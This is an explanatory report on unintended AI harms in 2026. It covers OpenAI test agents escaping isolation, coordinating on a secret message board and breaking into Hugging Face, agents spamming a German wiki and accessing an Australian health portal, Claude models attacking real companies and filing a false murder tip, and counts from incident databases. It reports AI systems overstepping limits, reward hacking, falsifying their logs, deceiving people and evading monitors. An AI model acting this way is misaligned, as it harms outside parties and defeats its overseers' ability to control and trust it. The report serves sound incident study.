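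The man came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to leave, so the doctors held him for psychiatric treatment against his will. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital. The doctors learned that ChatGPT was involved only when he was well enough to explain his diet. They published the case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*.

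They never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer, gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the answer the man received may have been true but dangerously incomplete. Under OpenAI's terms, its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions. As with the careless clerk and the invoices, the harm required both a bad answer and a person who acted on it without checking.

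### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident began with a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an AI model gets a piece of software with a known weakness and has to exploit it. To prove that it succeeded, the model must retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do at their most dangerous, so it ran them without many of the safeguards in its products.

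METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in early July 2026. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet, but the agents got past both limits. About 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

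Over several days the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained complete control of one. OpenAI traces most of the break-in to an unreleased research model, but agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* cites a Reuters report that the agents also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs. From 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained full administrative control of a group of research computers.

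The known damage was small for an intrusion of this size. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. The company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models, but it was still checking whether the attack had affected its partners' or customers' data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

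Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity on its network. It announced the connection on 21 July.

OpenAI could have noticed much sooner. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired the service and accidentally wiped an earlier message board. Those in charge of the repair didn't know how much the agents had been using it to communicate, so the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. According to a New York Times report in the database's file, two employees had warned top executives months earlier that the company was not doing enough about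 security.

### Four patterns behind the attack

OpenAI's investigation identified four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the attack: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

Most of the agents on the board soon got their flags through reward hacking, having worked out how to produce them without solving the tasks. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they had found the flag. METR's team judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

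The agents also rarely gave up. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the experts who built ExploitGym had suspected that a few tasks might be impossible, and the models came to the same view.

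This is consistent with reward hacking, since an agent given an impossible task can score only by cheating. An honest agent could have stopped and reported that the task was broken, but it would have earned no credit. OpenAI has since begun training models with graders that reward identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Unauthorised communication between agents seems to have grown out of legitimate teamwork. OpenAI trains some agents to divide a job among themselves, and it believes they carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Often an agent left itself a reminder in an outside system, and another agent found it and realised that the two could talk. The most severe forms of such communication became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model, which fits OpenAI's explanation but does not prove it.

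In the clearest example of an adopted goal, an agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and that its task did not extend to Hugging Face, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although no person had given approval.

Other agents held back. One read the board, concluded that the activity was "clearly unethical" and left, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. Roughly 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but we can't count them as refusals because some may have finished before it began. METR found that by the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then active on the board were taking part.

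OpenAI's evidence is strongest for persistence, where it has a count of tasks, and weakest for adopted goals, where it has mainly given examples. But in Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, which makes it more plausible that one agent's message could change another's behaviour.

OpenAI also faults its own precautions. It already had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI later ran the current version of the system on the old records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it improved its security. Commentators disagreed about whether agents that were trying to complete a task had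 gone "rogue".

### A German wiki and an Australian health portal

OpenAI's agents had left their test environment before the attack on Hugging Face. From mid-May 2026 they used DseWiki, a small German-language site about programming, to leave messages for one another. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, an AI-written summary in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives a figure of more than 18,000 messages. At one minute per edit, a volunteer would need 250 hours just to look through 15,000 edits, which is a considerable burden for a small site.

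Outside researchers documented the takeover, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about it for weeks. Reuters later reported that the agents had used ten more websites the same way, including a high-school chemistry teacher's site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers. The agents had not hacked these sites, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* compares the result to spam. The agents' test instructions did not allow them to communicate this way.

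OpenAI said it had considered the wiki case similar to misalignment already described in its research publications. It had historically treated misalignment as a research question, but said it now needed to disclose more because misalignment had begun to affect the outside world. This distinction matters to the people affected. A company responsible for a break-in to another company's servers knows it has to notify the victim, but it is less obvious whom to notify when a model writes on a stranger's website, and OpenAI had no rule for such cases.

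In *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, Cross (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026 and reached both public and restricted data on health spending. Cross does not describe the agent's task and mentions no patient records. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the breach, and apologised. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly rebuked the company for the late notice.

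### Anthropic's four break-ins

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed.

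All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a made-up company's computer and retrieve a hidden string. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises. So these models, unlike OpenAI's, could reach the internet without breaking out of anything. They also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's products have, and their instructions did not put any system off limits.

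| Model | What it did | Effect on outsiders | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable by accident, tried and failed to abandon the task, then broke into an outside machine | It gained administrator access, collected passwords and changed settings | No; it reached the limit on how much text it could process |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | It took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and deleted records | No; it recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it |
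| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software comes | Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used one system's credentials to enter a security company's database | No |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application | It gained unauthorised access | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

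When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. The public library's security system had removed the malicious package after about an hour.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the simulation. It also noted, cautiously, that only the newest of the three models it then knew were involved had stopped.

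On 9 September Anthropic largely withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. The most troubling case was Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model reasoned that if the internet were real, publishing the package would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that everything was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It went to great lengths to open an account with the library, even looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

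Anthropic's researchers tested whether the belief had guided the model's actions by restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changing the evidence it saw. If the model had attacked only because it thought the targets were fake, signs that they were real should have stopped it. These signs made Mythos 5 more willing to admit that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model the same computer outputs without the rest of the record, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

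Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and "recklessness", pursuing the task even when it could do harm. The faults varied between models. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped by itself, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck. That removes much of the support for the hopeful comparison between older and newer models.

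Anthropic has other evidence of improvement. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was a simulation, and this time they were right. We therefore can't tell how often they would attack a real company.

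The four cases were narrower than the attack on Hugging Face. Each run involved one model working alone on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. The cases also show that the classification of a harm can change. In July the break-ins looked like errors, because the models had apparently misread their surroundings. By September, closer examination of the reasoning behind the attacks had made misalignment the better label for at least the Mythos 5 case, since the model pursued its flag competently and discounted the signs that it should stop.

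### A false tip about a murder

On the night of 18 July 2026 another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, visited a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved killings. It filled in the tip form with an invented account, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and adding that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

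An Anthropic model gave a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, though no one had asked it to. Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

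The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. A detective who took it seriously might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, or questioned an innocent man who matched the description. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police found no breach of their systems. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the department called "unacceptable".

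Anthropic stopped the process that had produced the tip and added a check for future tests. It also turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, grouped the tip with several other cases, some of which involved American federal, state and local government websites. Models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the four break-ins.

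The tip resulted partly from incomplete instructions, as in the Lego task. Submitting a tip is an obvious example task on a page that exists to collect them, and a list of forbidden actions can't cover every website. But incomplete instructions are not the whole explanation, since Cross reports that an Anthropic agent also submitted a federal government form after being explicitly told not to.

### Meta and the British testers

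Meta's models may have done something similar. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), another AI-written entry in the same monitor, lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic as developers whose models escaped controlled environments and attacked outside platforms. The entry is weak evidence, because it reads as if all three companies' models attacked Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI and METR describe an attack by OpenAI's agents alone. Even without Meta, the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic make it unlikely that a quirk of one company's training fully explains the incidents, though the companies run similar tests and could have made similar mistakes in setting them up.

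*AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, by Liu and Gold, describes another case, which the government body AISI made public. AISI was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI with their safeguards lowered when Anthropic's most advanced model invented identities, used them to deceive real people, and tried to plant malicious code. The case is separate from the four break-ins, and Anthropic's September assessment does not cover it. The deception makes the case more worrying in one respect, because the model had to manipulate people as well as computers.

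### How far to trust the record

Most of these cases occurred in training or testing, many of them in tests where the model was told to hack something. Anthropic thinks the conduct in its four break-ins is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the product's safeguards are on. That is reasonable for hacking, but Haiku 4.5 was not in a hacking test when it wrote to the police, and Replit's agent was a commercial product that a customer was using. We can infer that unwanted actions occur both inside and outside the laboratory, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

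The developers are also the main source for what their own models did. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises examining the Hugging Face attack, with access to more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. Their remit covered little beyond the week of the attack and excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though METR states that every removal important to the conclusions is disclosed in the report.

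METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to models. Its team acknowledges that a worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders in factored into some of its judgements while drafting. The team had so much material that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

The transcripts are not fully reliable either. OpenAI's agents believed that a grader would read the record of their actions, so some of them looked for ways to falsify it. METR's team found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These probably don't change the overall account of what happened, but future investigators may not be able to assume that an agent's log is accurate.

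Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR wide access for its own investigation. For the other break-ins, outsiders still depend on the company's summaries. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects particularly to the assurance that product safeguards would have prevented the first three. It argues that nobody outside the company can evaluate that claim while Anthropic withholds the logs. Anthropic's own tests give some reason for caution. One of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it relied on the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

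The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, found no other case as serious, and disclosed the milder ones a month later. The organisations it reached in July had noticed nothing, and the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only because Anthropic told them. A developer that never searched its records would have had nothing to report. The cluster of cases in the summer of 2026 therefore reflects both more capable agents and a sudden effort to look for what they had done, and the public record does not let us separate the two.

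## How much recorded AI harm involves no malicious user?

Researchers count entries in incident databases to estimate how common unintended harm is, because a list of notable cases can't show this. Depending on the count, between a third and four-fifths of recorded cases did not have a malicious person as their main cause. The results differ because the counts cover different systems, use different definitions of malice and depend on what people chose to report.

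### How incident databases work

Members of the public and experts submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them and group the ones about the same event. By March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). It has optional fields for intent and cause, but contributors fill them in inconsistently, so anyone counting malicious incidents usually has to label them first.

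The OECD (2025) monitor uses software to gather news articles and group those about the same event. It lists about 17,000 incidents and hazards, which are dangers that have not yet done harm. A third repository, AIAAIC, collects incidents and controversies by hand.

The tracker described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* uses a language model to label 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, intent and type of harm. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human experts. On questions of cause and intent, every model matched the experts' agreed answers more often than the experts had initially matched each other. This result is encouraging, but the test used only ten incidents, and the team plans a larger one.

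Even a perfectly labelled database would cover only the harms that people reported. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes how readily people report a harm, how widely they use the systems involved, and how often each use goes wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 AI-assisted frauds and 1,000 AI failures in a year, each harming one person, and newspapers cover one fraud in ten but only one failure in fifty. A database built from those newspapers would hold 100 frauds and 20 failures. Failures would make up 17% of the entries, although they harmed as many people as the frauds did.

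Nobody knows the real reporting rates. Mengesha and colleagues expect news-based databases to contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or scattered harms. A deepfake of a film star is more likely to make the news than a thousand slightly wrong invoices. Companies also have little reason to publish faults they find in their own products. These biases probably make unintended harm look rarer than it is, although many victims of fraud may not report it either.

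Each entry also counts once, no matter how many people it concerns. In a case study, Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025. Their software estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few entries described large groups of users.

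### Harm from AI agents

The most detailed count of incidents involving agents comes from Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records, press reports and other incident databases, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They included a record only if they could retrieve a source and quote a passage that supported it. The registry defines agents broadly, including self-driving machines.

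Kumar and colleagues recorded how each event became public and, separately, whether a real party suffered harm. The last column of this table is derived from their figures.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm | Share of all realised harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 50% |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 | 47% |
| Vulnerability that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 | 1% |
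| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 2% |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 100% |

Failures with no adversary make up 19% of the registry's 487 records but 47% of the realised harms. More than half of the records are reported vulnerabilities and research demonstrations, which show that an attack is possible but have rarely hurt anyone. Counting every record as an "incident" would therefore greatly underestimate the share of harm that happened without an attacker.

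The 47% also depends on which systems count as agents. Kumar and colleagues give enough subtotals to work out the share for narrower groups.

| Group of records | Realised harms | Of these, with no adversary | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 184 | 87 | 47% |
| The agent itself acted | 124 | 77 | 62% |
| Generative AI only | 140 | about 44 | about 31% |
| Generative AI, and the agent itself acted | 81 | 34 | 42% |

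The share falls for generative AI because about half of the failures without an adversary were in physical machines that do not use it. The share rises among cases where the agent itself acted, because these exclude cases where the AI system was only the target of an attack or where a person acted on its output. For someone worried about coding agents and office assistants, 42% is the most relevant figure, although it is based on only 81 harms.

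None of these percentages is a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues warn that they sampled public disclosures, not deployed systems, so the registry cannot show how often agents fail or how risky it is to use one. The registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), states, "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." One research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted. Safeguards that work are rarely reported, and a malware campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record.

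One curator made or settled all of the labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so we don't know whether two people working separately would have chosen the same labels. The researchers also disclose a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents.

### What a test for attacks leaves out

Kumar and colleagues also used the registry to audit InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether agents resist prompt injection. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 17 tools that a user's agent might call with each of 62 attacks. In each case, the attacker's instructions reach the agent through a tool's response.

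All 1,054 cases therefore require an attacker, but 92 failures in the registry had none. Replit's agent deleted its user's live database after being told to change nothing, and an agent could pass the whole benchmark and still do the same. The benchmark's cases also cover only three of the registry's 12 categories of system: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

Kumar and colleagues suggest covering the missing failures by varying the agent's workload, its permissions, the state of the system it works on and the means of recovery, without adding any hostile text. InjecAgent is meant to test prompt injection, so leaving these out is not a fault, but a developer would be wrong to treat a good score as proof of general safety. Kumar and colleagues audited only this one benchmark, as an example, so the audit does not establish what safety tests in general leave out.

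### Agents that overstep their users' intentions

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers a narrower kind of event, in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It listed 44 incidents in June 2026. METR scores each on two scales, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains as follows:

- Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment or using resources it was not meant to use.
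- Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions, for example by lying to the user or erasing evidence.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. They range from incidents where the agent stayed within its task to those where it resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier.

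Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR also found that agents routinely overreached or deceived to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power.

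METR collects only misbehaviour by agents, so its total doesn't measure what share of AI harm is unintended. It also doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. METR found 18 incidents in its own tests and left out many less interesting cases of cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, so almost half of the catalogue depends on one company's willingness to disclose. Three more come from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The total also predates the July attack on Hugging Face.

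A looser definition produces a far larger number. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from users' public posts and sorts them with a language model. Nobody has verified the reports. The model rated the damage as negligible or minor in 79% of them and as significant or severe in another 739. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes by late September.

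### Counts that include deepfakes

Kumar and colleagues excluded deepfakes, which are fabricated images, recordings or videos of real people. Studies that include them usually find more malice.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, took 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and labelled them by hand. Failures in how people used a system were the commonest kind, with 301 incidents, or 60%. But this category includes much more than malice:

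| Failure in use | Incidents | Share of all 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud or sexual deepfakes | 198 | 40% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as a student's cheating | 80 | 16% |
| Improper use, where a user failed to check work that needed professional care | 23 | 5% |
| Contested use, where it was unclear whether anyone had used AI | 7 | 1% |

The rows add up to more than 301 because an incident could have several labels. Malicious use outnumbered careless use by almost nine to one, but 60% of all the incidents had no malicious-use label.

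That 60% includes disputes over how companies gathered their training data and artists' complaints about work that AI had replaced, so it doesn't measure autonomous failures alone. A closer measure is the category for faults in development and evaluation, which had 118 incidents, or 24%. The largest group in it was 56 hallucinations, in which a system presented false information as fact. But 19 incidents in the category involved people who deliberately prompted a system to misbehave, and the category also overlaps with careless use. When a lawyer filed citations that a chatbot had invented, Li and colleagues recorded both a hallucination and an improper use.

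Malicious use was the most common failure for systems that produce images, audio or video, while hallucination was prevalent among those that produce text. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic video. When users themselves were harmed, hallucination was the most common failure.

When a report left the outcome unclear, Li and colleagues assumed the worst plausible case, so their count includes harm that may not have occurred. For example, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they assumed that this was the wrong decision.

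*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) gives a higher figure for misuse. Of the 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database received between May and November 2025, it classed 81 (61%) as misuse and 36 (27%) as unreliable outputs. The 61% deserves little weight, partly because the study counts unintended uses of AI as misuse along with malicious ones. Its definition includes "shadow AI", which usually means employees using tools that their employer has not approved. The paper also contradicts itself, because its methods section gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and bias as the most prevalent failures.

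### About half intentional

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker covers all kinds of AI, and about half of its incidents are currently labelled "intentional". Malicious actors are the largest risk category, followed by failures and limitations of AI systems. The most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos.

As in the MIT repository, "intentional" is broader than "malicious". It includes, for example, a developer's decision to program a system to be biased. In an earlier set of 988 incidents labelled under the same scheme, the AI Incident Database's pages show 560 (57%) as unintentional, 416 (42%) as intentional and 12 as unclear. Only 283 (29%) fell under malicious actors and misuse, so at least 133 of the intentional incidents were in other risk categories.

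The proportion of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, while the proportion caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. AI systems may have become more reliable, but a large increase in deepfakes would produce the same trend even if the number of failures had grown. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

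Editors' choices also affect the mix of incidents. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorts the 109 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from February to April 2026. About half fall into plainly hostile categories: 22 scams, 16 cases of political misinformation, 11 of sexual abuse or harassment, and five of cybercrime or similar abuse. Another 24 concern unreliable documents, physical accidents, or agents that damaged their users' work, and the rest are harder to classify.

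During those months, however, Atherton was searching news and fact-checking services in south-eastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. At least nine of the 22 scams come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and most of those date from 2024 or earlier. Fact-checkers spend much of their time exposing fakes, so a search of their work will find many of them. If Atherton had searched court filings instead, invented citations might have been the most common incident.

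### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lowest share of incidents to malice. It covers 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor, and classifies each by a single main failure.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, design and governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
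| Technical failure of the model | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Malicious use accounts for 228 of the misuse cases, or 17% of all the incidents. In one technical failure, at a school near Baltimore in 2025, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. In another case, a deployment failure, Snap put a chatbot into an app that many children used, and it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

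The 17% probably underestimates how often a malicious person was involved. In 447 incidents, the main harm to the child was sexualisation or sexual exploitation, so at least 219 of those had a main failure other than malicious use. Some may have involved a companion chatbot that turned sexual by itself. In others, Jiao and colleagues may have mainly blamed a company for breaking the rules or ignoring what is appropriate for children, even though a person deliberately made an abusive image.

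Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failures provisional. Before the coders settled their differences, their agreement on the main failure scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0.80 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions. The distinction between improper and malicious use was one of those they agreed on least.

### The range that the data allow

The studies address different questions, so averaging their results would make little sense. The table below compares them. The meaning of "no malice" varies slightly by row, depending on the labels each study used.

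| Study | What it counts | No malice recorded | The AI system itself failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, all agents | 184 realised harms, no deepfakes | 47% | up to 47% |
| Kumar and colleagues, generative AI only | 140 realised harms, no deepfakes | about 31% | up to 31% |
| Li and colleagues | 499 generative-AI incidents | 60% | about 24% |
| Huwyler | 133 incidents of all kinds | 39% | 27% |
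| MIT AI Risk Initiative | 1,600 incidents of all kinds | about half | no comparable figure |
| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331 incidents involving children | 83% | 15% |

The third column is high for Li and for Jiao because both studies include many harms that came from companies' decisions, such as how to gather data or whom to offer a product to. The fourth column excludes those harms, so it comes closer to measuring autonomous failure. Kumar and colleagues report the highest figures in that column because they left out deepfakes and disputes over training data, and because agents can do damage without anyone acting on their output.

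Uneven reporting could change any of these numbers substantially. If attacks on and by agents are twice as likely to reach the registry as failures are, failures would actually make up about 65% of realised harms instead of 47%. If failures are twice as likely to reach it, they would actually make up about 32%.

In the public record, about 30% to 80% of cases had no malicious person as their main cause, and the AI system itself failed in roughly 15% to 50%. The 80% figure depends on children's incidents, and the 50% figure depends on self-driving machines. For generative AI across all its uses, the best single study is by Li and colleagues, who found malicious use in 40% of incidents and a system fault in about 24%.

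## Does public debate really emphasise misuse?

English-language news up to October 2024 covered malicious use of AI more than AI systems' own failures, but it covered economic harms such as lost jobs slightly more than misuse. Surveys of the public give weaker support to the claim that debate emphasises misuse. Americans mention jobs far more often than either misuse or loss of control, and when they imagine a chatbot going wrong, they usually think of a bad answer. Experts narrowly rank AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks as their top worries. All of this evidence predates the agent incidents of July 2026.

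### News in six countries

Counting news articles is the most direct test of the claim. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They searched a global news index for 40 keywords, including "chatbot", "deepfake" and "driverless car". After removing press releases and news aggregators, they had 178,172 web addresses, but they could retrieve the text of only 31,252 articles because of paywalls and dead links.

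They then used the language model GPT-4o to find articles that described an effect of an AI system and to summarise every negative effect. This produced 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles. GPT-4o then sorted each summary into one of the seven risk domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The researchers had sorted 300 summaries by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs well, with a score of 0.90 where 1 is perfect.

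The table below adds up their counts for the six countries. Many articles described several harms, so the shares total more than 100%.

| Risk domain | Articles | Share of all 12,385 |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4,477 | 36% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4,099 | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 2,494 | 20% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 2,366 | 19% |
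| Misinformation | 2,359 | 19% |
| Privacy and security | 1,850 | 15% |
| Human-computer interaction, such as overreliance | 1,150 | 9% |

About 1.7 times as many articles mentioned misuse as mentioned system failures. But two-thirds of the articles did not mention misuse, so news coverage did not present AI risk mainly as a problem of malicious users.

Misuse comes second overall largely because American outlets supplied 64% of the articles. It came first in four of the six countries.

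| Country | Articles | Misuse | Socioeconomic and environmental | System failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 31% | 37% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 38% | 37% | 19% |
| India | 1,255 | 35% | 29% | 15% |
| Australia | 561 | 39% | 35% | 14% |
| Israel | 266 | 35% | 25% | 21% |
| South Africa | 206 | 33% | 45% | 18% |

If each country counts equally, misuse and socioeconomic harm are almost level, at 35.0% and 34.6%. Misuse received more coverage than system failures in every country, from about 1.5 times as much in the United States to 2.7 times as much in Australia. The Israeli and South African figures are the least certain because they come from so few articles.

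The sample is limited to free English-language articles. The choice of keywords may also have influenced the mix, since a search for "deepfake" will mostly return stories about deliberate fakes, and one for "driverless car" will return stories about crashes. The count gives equal weight to a long investigation of a faulty system and a passing mention of fraud, so it measures how often journalists raised a risk, but not how prominently.

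### How the categories affect the ranking

The MIT repository puts most misuse in one domain but spreads unintended harm across several, so only some of that harm falls under "system failures". A story about a chatbot inventing a fact belongs under misinformation, which the repository defines partly as false information that a system produces inadvertently. A story about a lending model that rejects too many minority applicants belongs under discrimination, and one about a doctor who trusts an AI's wrong diagnosis belongs under human-computer interaction.

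If we count discrimination and misinformation together with system failures, between 20% and 58% of the articles cover at least one of the three, depending on how much they overlap. At 58%, unintended harm would have had far more coverage than misuse. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and some of these articles concern deliberate harm, or neither deliberate nor unintended harm. So misuse clearly got more coverage than system failures alone, but we can't tell whether it got more than unintended harm as a whole.

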